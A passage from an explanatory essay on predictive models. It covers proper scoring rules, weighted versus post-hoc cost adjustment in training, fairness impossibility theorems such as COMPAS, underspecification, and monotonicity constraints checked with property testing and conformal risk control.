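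The evidence that every system has every flaw is weaker. Wang and colleagues checked eight systems against the seven flaws and found some evidence for all 56 combinations, but for more than half, the evidence was partial or circumstantial. They blame this largely on companies' secrecy. They chose the eight for their serious consequences and wide use, not as a random sample of the 47 systems they had found.

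The claim that technical fixes fail is the most doubtful step. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that biases from a bad label are fixable, and a new target removed most of the disparity they had measured, though it took outside researchers with unusual access to the algorithm's data to discover the problem. Wang and colleagues accept that developers can address some flaws, for example by measuring the effects of decisions or using simpler models, but they regard each such change as a move away from predictive optimization, which makes the claim partly true by definition.

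Researchers also disagree about how often a prediction is enough to make a decision. In 2015 Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argued that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Their main example was withholding hip and knee replacements from patients likely to die within a year of surgery. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of recipients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that this would wrongly delay surgery for nearly four people for each futile operation avoided, and that the model leaves out how much each patient would gain from a new joint.

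The most common reply is that people are no better. The psychologist Inzlicht argues in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* that algorithms using structured data predict job performance better than unstructured interviews do, and that algorithms can reduce parole boards' errors in both directions. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, biased, costly and arbitrary. An interviewer who is impressed by confidence is also using a proxy, and doesn't know how rejected candidates would have performed.

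This reply is strong where the only alternative is an official's intuition, but Wang and colleagues suggest others, such as lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or simple public categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. People could understand these rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. Keeping a human decision-maker alongside the score does not fully solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues found that the choice between two models barely affected admissions, but they caution that this finding does not address objections such as a mismatched target.

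The argument also has less force when little is at stake. Wang and colleagues would ask much less of a travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday than of a court that detains people before trial. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they replaced the claim that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that it fails "on its own terms". They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. To show this, a court would have to compare its algorithm with its judges, and it would probably have data only on arrests among the defendants it had released.

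## Should costs and values go into the training loss?

After choosing a target, developers must choose a loss. It usually works better to train a model to give accurate probabilities, and to weigh the errors afterwards when someone turns the probabilities into decisions, than to build people's values into the loss. For example, a hospital that fears missed pneumonia more than false alarms could penalise misses more heavily in training, but in one careful set of experiments this made models worse even by the hospital's own standard. Weighing the errors afterwards fails for some simple models, and it cannot settle conflicts between values.

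### Why the Brier score favours true probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose an event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so its expected value is

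*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) applies the same split to a whole model. The model's average squared error equals its average squared distance from the true probabilities plus an amount due to chance. Minimising the error therefore finds the available model closest to the true probabilities, even though nobody can observe them.

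Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events. If the true probability is 0.6, a report of 0.6 has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.4. A model trained on absolute error would learn to output only 0 or 1.

### Means and medians

When the target is a quantity, the loss also determines which feature of the distribution the model learns. Suppose five similar patients stay in hospital for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 22 days. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the mean, 6 days, and the one with the lowest absolute error is the median, 2 days. A ward manager planning beds needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of patients gives the total days of bed use. The median is more useful to a patient who asks how long people usually stay. Statisticians say that squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median,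 and other losses elicit other features. If each day of underestimation is penalized nine times as heavily as a day of overestimation, the best forecast is the 90th percentile.

Nobody can recover one of these answers from another after training. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) describes an outcome that is 0 with 40% probability and is otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1. Its median is about 0.83 and its mean is 0.54. (The paper prints the mean as 0.45, apparently by mistake.) Yes-or-no events are easier because a single probability describes the whole distribution.

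### Prizes for rank

A proper score can still reward distorted forecasts if forecasters care about their rank. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a probability of 0.6, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 0.6 and the organisers break the tie at random, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 0.61 while the others report 0.6, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, and their expected Brier score worsens only from 0.24 to 0.2401.

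Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true distribution for every question and faced 30 others. This player finished in the top three 13.46% of the time with truthful forecasts and 17.3% after distorting two of them. The benefit of distorting one forecast was much smaller in tournaments with more than about ten questions. A lottery in which better scores earn more tickets would reduce the incentive to distort. Developers can also reward distorted forecasts, even when no forecaster intends to win, by testing many models on a few questions and keeping the one that comes first.

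Sempere and Lawsen also found that the score used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was itself improper at the time. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time that a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". Forecasters will know the answer after two weeks and can then report 0. Their early forecast *p* therefore makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if not. The expected score is

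0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is about 0.74. A forecaster who believed 10% would have done best to report 74%. Giving those two weeks the same weight in both cases makes the score proper again. The company behind the site said it had already pointed out the flaw during an American government forecasting competition, but the other participants voted not to correct it.

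### Two ways to use the same costs

Suppose doctors consider a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has pneumonia with probability *p*, the expected harm is 99*p* without treatment and 1 − *p* with it. Treatment is better when 99*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 0.01.

A developer can train the model in the ordinary way and then apply this cutoff. Alternatively, the developer can multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99 during training. The output that minimises the weighted loss is no longer *p* but 99*p*/(99*p* + 1 − *p*):

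| True probability | Best output under the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 |

The hospital would then treat patients with an output above 0.5, who are exactly the patients with a true probability above 0.01. In theory, the two methods lead to the same decisions. Many developers expect weighting to work better in practice because it gives more weight in training to the errors with the highest costs. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), for example, presents the argument that a model should do better if training uses the same costs as the evaluation. Autor and colleagues call this idea the aligned learning premise, and their experiments contradict it.

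### Training without the weights did better

Autor and colleagues tested internal and external alignment by training one model with a weighted loss and another with an unweighted loss, then converting the second model's probabilities with the formula above. If the converted probabilities have a lower weighted loss than the first model's, weighting has failed internally, because training on the weighted loss did not minimise it. If they lead to decisions with higher utility than the first model's, weighting has failed externally.

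The researchers trained a 121-layer neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one condition or none, to tell the conditions apart. In each of the main experiments, one condition had 99 times the weight of any other class. They also trained an image model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and gave the extra weight to the hardest class in each. The table shows averages over five runs. Utility here is the share of correct answers, with the heavily weighted class counting for more.

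| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, trained with weights | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
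| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every row. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones. The differences in utility are smaller, because a slightly better probability rarely changes the decision. The adjustment is still needed, since without it the unweighted models did worse than the weighted ones for pneumonia.

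It may seem odd that training on a loss can give a worse result on that same loss. This could not happen if training always found the best possible model, but real training ends with an imperfect one, and the loss influences which one. Autor and colleagues distinguish between learning how likely each class is and choosing an output on the basis of what the model has learned. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but a weaker one for learning. ("Incentive" here means how far the loss falls when the model improves, not a motive.)

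Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of pneumonia, and further training would let it split them into halves with chances of 50% and 90%. The split would lower the group's average loss by 17% under the ordinary logistic loss. Under the weighted loss, the model would already output 0.996 for the whole group, and the split would change this only to 0.990 and 0.999, lowering the loss by 7%. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not help, because developers would compensate by training in smaller steps.

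Losing this distinction could affect treatment even at a hospital with a cutoff of 0.01, which would treat all of these patients anyway. The features of an X-ray that separate a 50% risk from a 90% risk probably also help to separate 0.5% from 2%, and the hospital would treat only the patient at 2%.

Another, simpler cause may be the small number of pneumonia images. Only about 0.3% of the training images, or roughly 190, showed pneumonia, and weighted training relies heavily on them, so it can easily learn their quirks. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it predicts that the unweighted model should do better even without the adjustment. Their reason is not decisive, because an unadjusted model's outputs are on the wrong scale for the weighted loss.

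### Where a later cutoff is not enough

The choice between the two methods may matter little for ordinary risk scorers. Three of the same economists studied a model that only classified X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small. Autor and colleagues expect weighting to do more damage in problems with many classes. They also note that weighting increases the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it might be better for some easy tasks.

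Some papers defend weighting. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) points out that researchers often do not know the best cutoff in advance, whereas 0.5 is often suitable after weighting. On data about drugs that injure the liver, weighting raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, from 0.65 to 0.66 and made calibration slightly worse. This argument is weaker when doctors have stated their costs, because the cutoff then follows from the costs. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only the last layer of a neural network. It finds that weighting lowers the error on the worst-served class when the classes are hard to separate but raises it when they are easy to separate. However, its unweighted model gets no later adjustment, so its comparison differs from the one Autor and colleagues made.

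Choosing the cutoff after training can also fail if the model is too simple. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, where the true probability is *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂). If the right cutoff is 0.5, the best rule is to act when *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂, and if it is 0.2, to act when *x*₁ is greater than a quarter of *x*₂. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Changing the cutoff after training shifts the model's decision boundary but cannot tilt it, so each set of costs needs its own training. Many bedside scoring sheets are linear models.

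Even a calibrated model can lead to bad decisions near the cutoff, because calibration concerns averages, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.008 to a group of patients, half with a risk of 0.001 and half with a risk of 0.015. The score is calibrated, but a treatment cutoff of 0.01 leaves the higher-risk half untreated.

### One predictor for many losses

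One heart-risk score might guide both the decision to recommend daily aspirin and the decision to insert a catheter, and the costs of error differ greatly between the two. Gopalan and colleagues therefore proposed omniprediction, which means training one predictor that works well for many losses, including some that nobody has thought of yet. A predictor *f* is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class of rival models if, for every loss ℓ in the family, there is a conversion rule *k* such that

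E[ℓ(*Y*, *k*(*f*(*X*)))] ≤ E[ℓ(*Y*, *c*(*X*))] + ε

for every rival *c*, where ε is a small tolerance. The conversion rule depends on the loss but requires no new data. For pneumonia, it is simply "treat above 0.01".

Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibration, the fairness condition that scores be calibrated within many overlapping groups, is enough to guarantee this for most convex losses. (A convex loss, such as squared error, has a curve that never bends downwards.) The main idea fits in a few steps:

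1. Take all the patients with the same score *v*. In its covariance form, multicalibration means that no rival's outputs are correlated with the outcome within this set.
2. A rival's average output is therefore the same for the patients who turn out to be ill as for those who do not.
3. With a convex loss, replacing a rival's varying outputs with their average cannot increase the expected loss. The rival does no better than a single action applied to everyone in the set.
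4. A share *v* of these patients are ill, so anyone who knows the costs can work out the best single action from *v* alone.

This does not extend to all non-convex losses, and an omnipredictor may have to be more complex than any of the models it is compared with. In the example with two features, no linear model could be an omnipredictor.

The guarantee also required far more data at first. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the number of cases a 2023 method needed grew as 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for minimising a single loss. If ε is 0.1 and we ignore constants, that is ten billion cases instead of 100. The 2025 paper gives near-optimal algorithms, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) extends the theory to predictors that always give the same patient the same score.

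Pool Adjacent Violators, an algorithm published in 1955, gives a weaker guarantee. It sorts cases by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scored group has the smaller share of positive outcomes. If two equally large groups with scores of 0.3 and 0.4 have positive shares of 0.4 and 0.2, both get a new score of 0.3. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the result is an omnipredictor against all rivals that change the original scores without reversing their order. A hospital could apply the algorithm to a model it already owns.

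### When stated values conflict

Keeping costs out of training also lets people see a cutoff of 0.01, argue about it and change it without retraining the model. But some sets of values cannot all be satisfied at once, whether people apply them during training or afterwards.

The best-known conflict concerns COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true and that the second can lead to the first.

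In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates of reoffending. In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags reoffend (its precision), and the tool fails to flag 30% of those who reoffend (its miss rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
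| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

The general formula comes from the same steps. In a group of *N* people with base rate *b* and miss rate *m*, the tool correctly flags *Nb*(1 − *m*) people. If its precision is *v*, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* false positives for each correct flag. Dividing the false positives by the *N*(1 − *b*) people who do not reoffend gives

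false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same precision *v* and miss rate *m* but different base rates *b*, their false-positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and miss rates, the formula gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

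*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cutoff. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates: scores are calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and people who turn out negative do too.

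To see why, let the average score be *s* for positives and *t* for negatives in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *b*, so *bs* + (1 − *b*)*t* = *b*. This can hold for two different values of *b* only if *s* is 1 and *t* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

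### Replies to the impossibility results

Some researchers reply that small violations are acceptable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting criteria at once. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) explain why accuracy helps in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the violations equals the Brier score times the difference between one group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. In the example above, group A makes up 71% of the people who reoffend and 38% of those who do not, a difference of 0.33. A Brier score of 0.2 would give a total of 0.066, and halving the Brier score would halve the total. Changing a model without making it more accurate can only move unfairness from one form to another.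 However, violations in opposite directions cancel out in this sum, so a model with a small total may still treat one group badly.

Another reply separates scores from decisions, much as Autor and colleagues do. Reich and Vijaykumar, as described by Elzayn and Goldin, keep the scores calibrated within each group and equalise error rates only in the decisions based on them. This works only under certain conditions. If base rates differ between groups, the decisions also no longer have equal precision. But base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal precision and equal error rates can coexist when people adjust their behaviour to the decision rule.

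Other replies deny that all the criteria matter equally. In one example, everyone in one room has a coin with a 60% chance of heads, everyone in another has a coin with a 40% chance, and a predictor knows these chances. It predicts heads for everyone in the first room and tails for everyone in the second. Among people whose coins land tails, its false-positive rate is 100% in the first room and 0% in the second, yet it has treated nobody unfairly. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that fairness requires calibration but not equal error rates. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute responds that the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Unlike the predictor in the example, a risk scorer does not know anyone's true chance of reoffending.

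*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the claim by calibration's defenders that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. It objects that this claim ignores the reference-class problem, because the score may still be miscalibrated in other groups to which a person belongs. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. Groups A and B have the same ratio, since each has as many false positives as false negatives, although their false-positive rates differ by a factor of four.

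Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma arises from analysing one decision in isolation. A court could also ask why the base rates differ and what happens to people with high scores. As Chouldechova notes, some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive does much less harm in those cases than when it leads to detention.

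A developer who leaves fairness out of the loss is still choosing between calibration and equal error rates. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings ordinary training tends to produce scores calibrated within groups. They also show that the closer such a model comes to the lowest possible loss, the more strongly it violates equal error rates. A court that buys a model trained only for accuracy will therefore usually get calibrated scores and unequal error rates, even if nobody there has considered which criterion matters more.

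## Can required behaviour be specified for the whole model?

Developers can specify some kinds of behaviour for a whole model. For example, they can require that predicted survival never rise with cancer stage, and training can enforce that rule for every patient. Enforcing the rule often reduces accuracy only slightly or not at all, because ordinary training leaves many equally accurate models to choose from. Enforcing a rule on a finished model is harder, and knowing whether the rule is right is harder still.

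### Equally accurate models can behave differently

A training procedure is underspecified if it can yield many models that test equally well but behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem by repeatedly training the same models with different random starting values.

One of these models predicts every six hours whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The researchers had the records of 703,782 American patients and trained 15 versions, with five sets of starting values for each of three network designs. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main measure of accuracy. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

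A model that had learned mainly about kidneys should have coped well with the altered records. But hospitals test most patients' blood in the morning and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test partly reveals what the staff already suspect. On the altered records, the models' scores fell and varied more. Between two versions that differed only in their starting values, most of the decisions changed by the alterations were for different patients or different times.

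The same thing happened with ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between versions on 287 images from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one.

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that works in the training data but has little to do with the intended task. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. A model that ignored the ink would have done worse on the test images, because the ink recorded a doctor's opinion. The kidney model, by contrast, was just as accurate when the researchers removed the time of day from its data. Removing a shortcut such as the ink will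 lower the test score, but if some of the equally accurate models behave well, requiring one of those need not reduce accuracy.

Overman and colleagues connect underspecification with goal misgeneralisation, as in the agent that seeks red things instead of doors. Underspecification can also be a failure of outer alignment. If the designers want a model that ignores the clock, but nothing in the loss or the data favours such a model, their design specification is incomplete.

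D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down each requirement and building a stress test for it, such as changing one input and checking how the output changes. They found that results on one stress test were often a poor predictor of results on another, so developers have to test each requirement separately.

### Nine rules for a cancer model

Vallon and colleagues specified such requirements for their prostate cancer model. They asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival with everything else unchanged. Where a majority agreed on a direction, the team discussed the feature with their main clinical collaborator. This produced a list of nine features for which an increase must never raise predicted survival: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, and two Gleason grades, which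 describe how abnormal the cancer cells look.

An unconstrained model trained on the full training set broke these rules. To check this, the researchers set every test patient's tumour stage to the lowest value, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each higher stage. The resulting curve should only fall as the stage increases, but it rose in places, and so did the curves for PSA and one of the Gleason grades. Some of the rises were at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain them. A neural network trained on the same data gave a curve of a different shape, which also broke the rule.

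The researchers then trained the model again with the nine rules built in. Their model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. If no single tree's output rises with cancer stage, the sum cannot rise either, so the software only has to reject any split that would make a tree break the rule. The rules then hold for every patient, including kinds of patient absent from the data.

The AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints. Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison for 18 training set sizes between 100 and 8,000 patients, with 300 random training sets of each size. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds did equally well with more. Their predictions for individual patients still differed, and this difference shrank as the training sets grew but levelled off above zero.

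Although the model is flexible, some rules make it less accurate. When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall as age, stage and the rest increased, the models did significantly worse at every size.

This is good evidence that the nine rules suit the data as a group, but weaker evidence for each rule alone, because one mistaken rule could go unnoticed among eight good ones. Both of the study's accuracy measures depend only on how a model ranks patients, so neither would reveal a loss of calibration.

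Averaging the curves can also hide violations. If a later stage raises one patient's prediction by 0.05 and lowers another's by 0.10, the average falls and the curve does not show that the first prediction moved the wrong way. Another problem is that some of the imaginary patients used to compute the curves could not exist. Doctors derive the overall stage group partly from the tumour stage, so a patient cannot move to the highest tumour stage while his stage group remains the same.

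### Alignment as membership in a set

Overman and colleagues define an aligned model as a member of a set of functions, here called *P*, and the nine rules fit this definition. For the cancer model, *P* could contain every function whose output never rises with tumour stage. A model in *P* can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives every patient a survival probability of 0.749 belongs to *P* because its output never rises with tumour stage.

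Checking directly whether a function has a property *P* would mean trying every combination of inputs. Property testing, a branch of computer science, addresses the easier problem of distinguishing functions that have the property from those that are far from having it. A function is ε-far from *P* if its output would have to change on more than a fraction ε of inputs for it to have the property. A suitable tester makes a few random queries, always accepts a function that has the property, and rejects an ε-far function with probability at least ρ(ε), called the detection probability. Repeating the test about 1/ρ(ε) times is enough to catch most ε-far functions.

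The main example in the paper is a model that predicts the electrical output of a power plant from 9,568 past records. Engineers expect output to fall as exhaust vacuum, a measurement taken at the steam turbine, rises. The tester works as follows:

1. Pick one record at random.
2. Copy it, and replace the vacuum in the copy with a value drawn at random from the data.
3. Get the model's prediction for both.
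4. Reject the model if the record with the higher vacuum has the higher prediction.

If the model predicts 450 megawatts at the lower vacuum and 451.5 at the higher one, the tester rejects it.

### From a test to a band

A company that has bought a model often cannot retrain it. Overman and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and put a band around each prediction, from λ⁻ below it to λ⁺ above it. The tester now compares bands and rejects only if the whole band at the higher vacuum lies above the whole band at the lower one.

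Conformal risk control sets the width. It grew out of conformal prediction, a statistical method that puts intervals around a model's predictions so that, on average, at least a chosen share of new outcomes fall inside them. The method works for any model, as long as new cases come from the same source as the data used to set the intervals. Conformal risk control extends it from missed outcomes to any loss that cannot grow as the intervals widen. In this case the loss is 1 when the tester rejects and 0 when it accepts. Given *n* calibration records and a target failure rate α, the method picks the narrowest band for which

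(failed tests + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen test as a failure. Overman and colleagues set aside 15% of the power plant records, or about 1,435, for calibration. With α at 5%, at most 70 tests may fail. Of the many pairs of λ⁻ and λ⁺ that meet this limit, they choose the one with the smallest sum.

This is what happens to the predictions of 450 and 451.5 with the average allowances from 30 random splits of the data:

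| Target failure rate | λ⁺ | λ⁻ | Top of band at lower vacuum | Bottom of band at higher vacuum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.76 | 450.51 | 450.74 | Fails |
| 5% | 1.09 | 1.61 | 451.09 | 449.89 | Passes |

A band is inconvenient for anyone who needs a single number. To measure accuracy, the researchers drew one line through the band, from its top at the lowest vacuum to its bottom at the highest. They compared this adjusted model with the original and with a model trained under the constraint. The table gives the mean squared errors for the 5% target, where lower is better.

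| Dataset and rule | Error, original | Error, adjusted | Error, constrained | Failed tests, original | Failed tests, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant: output falls with vacuum | 10.19 | 11.42 | 16.21 | 75% | 5% |
| Abalone: age rises with shell weight | 5.41 | 5.63 | 5.45 | 58% | 4% |
| Concrete: strength rises with cement | 24.15 | 24.37 | 22.44 | 47% | 4% |

The constrained models fail no tests. For abalone and concrete, they were also more accurate than the adjusted ones, though they had the advantage of also training on the calibration data. Only the power plant model lost much accuracy under the constraint, with its typical error rising from about 3.2 to 4.0 megawatts.

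The 75% failure rate is puzzling. If predictions had no consistent relation to vacuum, about half of the tests would fail, so this model must usually predict more output at a higher vacuum. The first version of the paper gave 17% for the same plant, and the later version does not explain the change.

Reading the adjusted model's columns together makes it look better than it is, because the 5% is for the band and the error of 11.42 is for the line. Suppose the prediction of 450 is for a vacuum at the 30th percentile and 451.5 is for one at the 40th. The line adds about 0.28 to the first and 0.01 to the second, giving 450.28 and 451.51, which are still in the wrong order.

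### What the guarantee covers

The first version of the paper, which Overman and colleagues posted in June 2024, contained a stronger theorem: with probability at least 1 − α, the band contains a function that is at most α-far from having the property. The proof does not support this, because conformal risk control limits only the average failure rate over all possible calibration samples. Suppose α is 5%, and 80% of calibration samples lead to bands that fail 6% of tests, while the other 20% lead to bands that fail 1%. The average failure rate is 5%, but only 20% of the bands meet the target.

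That version also let only one of the two predictions move. Its upward allowance was 0.96 at the 10% target, which is too small to raise 450 to 451.5, and 1.94 at the 5% target, which is enough. But corrections that work one at a time may not work together. Suppose the predictions are 450, 451, 452 and 453 in order of rising vacuum, and each can move by up to 1 in either direction. Any one of them can be moved to match an unchanged neighbour. However, the first cannot go above 451 and the last cannot go below 452, so every function within the band must rise somewhere.

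The latest version fixes both problems. The tester compares two bands, and if every possible pair passes, a suitable function exists. Its value at each vacuum is the lowest band top found at that vacuum or any lower one. The theorem's conclusion is now weaker. The probability that the band is ε-far from the property is at most α/ρ(ε), where ε-far means that every function with the property falls outside the band on more than a share ε of inputs.

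This guarantee follows from the average, but it is weak. Overman and colleagues give the monotonicity tester a detection probability of ε². With α at 5%, the chance that every falling function leaves the band on more than half of the inputs is at most 0.05/0.25, or 20%. For more than 30% of the inputs, the limit is 56%. Below about 22% of the inputs, the limit exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no information.

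Even ε² overestimates the tester's chance of noticing a fault. Suppose a model orders 1,000 vacuum values correctly, except that it gets 500 neighbouring pairs the wrong way round by more than the band can absorb. Any falling function has to leave the band at one point in each pair, and so at half of all inputs. The formula then gives the tester a nearly one in four chance of noticing, but only one random pair in 1,000 is faulty. That 0.1% failure rate is far below the 5% target, so the procedure would not widen the band. The proof wrongly assumes that two points where a falling function misses the band must also clash with each other. The example is artificial, though ensembles of decision trees do produce jagged curves. A tester that also compared neighbouring values would catch this pattern.

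Property tests can contain mistakes. The paper's second property is concavity, or diminishing returns. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. The test printed in the latest version rejects a model when its prediction for the middle of three inputs lies above the line between the outer two predictions, so it tests for the opposite shape. The first version had the direction right but compared the middle prediction with the average of the outer two, even when the middle input was not halfway between the outer two inputs. That test would reject some straight lines, which count as concave.

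When a rule concerns a single feature, the owner of a finished model can enforce it more simply, using only queries. Suppose the rule is that predicted survival must not rise from one stage to the next, and a model predicts 0.80, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.60 for one patient at four successive stages. Replacing each value with the lowest so far gives 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60. Replacing each with the highest from that stage onward gives 0.80, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.60. Neither sequence rises, so their average (0.80, 0.72, 0.72, 0.60) doesn't either. The averaged predictions obey the rule for every patient at every stage tried, though the owner would have to test their accuracy again. The band is still useful for measuring how badly a model breaks a rule, and Overman and colleagues' method also applies to properties that can't be repaired this easily.

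### Why more data does not help with biased labels

Such rules are still needed with larger models and datasets, which help when violations come from noise but not when the labels are systematically wrong.

Suppose that 550 of 1,000 patients at stage 3 survive for ten years, and 500 of 1,000 at stage 4. The cancer registry wrongly lists 100 of the stage 4 patients who died as alive. Recorded survival is then 55% at stage 3 and 60% at stage 4. A model trained on ten times as many patients from the same registry would learn the same two figures more precisely.

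Overman and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified neural network, whose first layer has random, fixed weights, so that training sets only the last layer. Each label is *g*(*X*) + *h*(*X*) plus random noise, where *g* has the required property and *h* is a systematic error. Both are polynomials in *d* features, and *h* has the higher degree. Given enough data, what the network learns depends on its number of hidden units *N*:

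- If *N* is larger than about *d* to the power of *g*'s degree, but smaller than *d* to the power of *h*'s degree, the network learns *g* but cannot fully learn *h*. If the bias is also small enough, the network has the property without any constraint.
- If *N* is larger than *d* to the power of *h*'s degree, the network learns both and breaks the rule. Adding a constraint then changes the model, however much data there is.

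With 100 features, a linear *g* and an *h* of degree 4, the boundaries are roughly 100 units and 100 million units. In a simulation where the bias affected only a fraction of the labels, a network with five units correctly predicted a steady rise, but one with 5,000 units did not.

The abstract concludes that trained models "will always require alignment techniques" if their data contains even small biases. This claim is broader than the theorem, which covers one simplified kind of network and assumes that every model close to *g* + *h* breaks the rule. The good behaviour of small networks also depends on the error being more complicated than the truth. If the registry's mistakes grew linearly with stage, a small network would learn them too.

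A constraint removes the wrong ordering but does not make the predictions correct. In the registry example, the best fit whose predictions never rise with stage gives both stage 3 and stage 4 a figure of 57.5%. This makes the predictions more accurate overall. The error for stage 4, where the true figure is 50%, shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5, but the error for stage 3 grows from zero to 2.5.

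### Which values can be written as shapes

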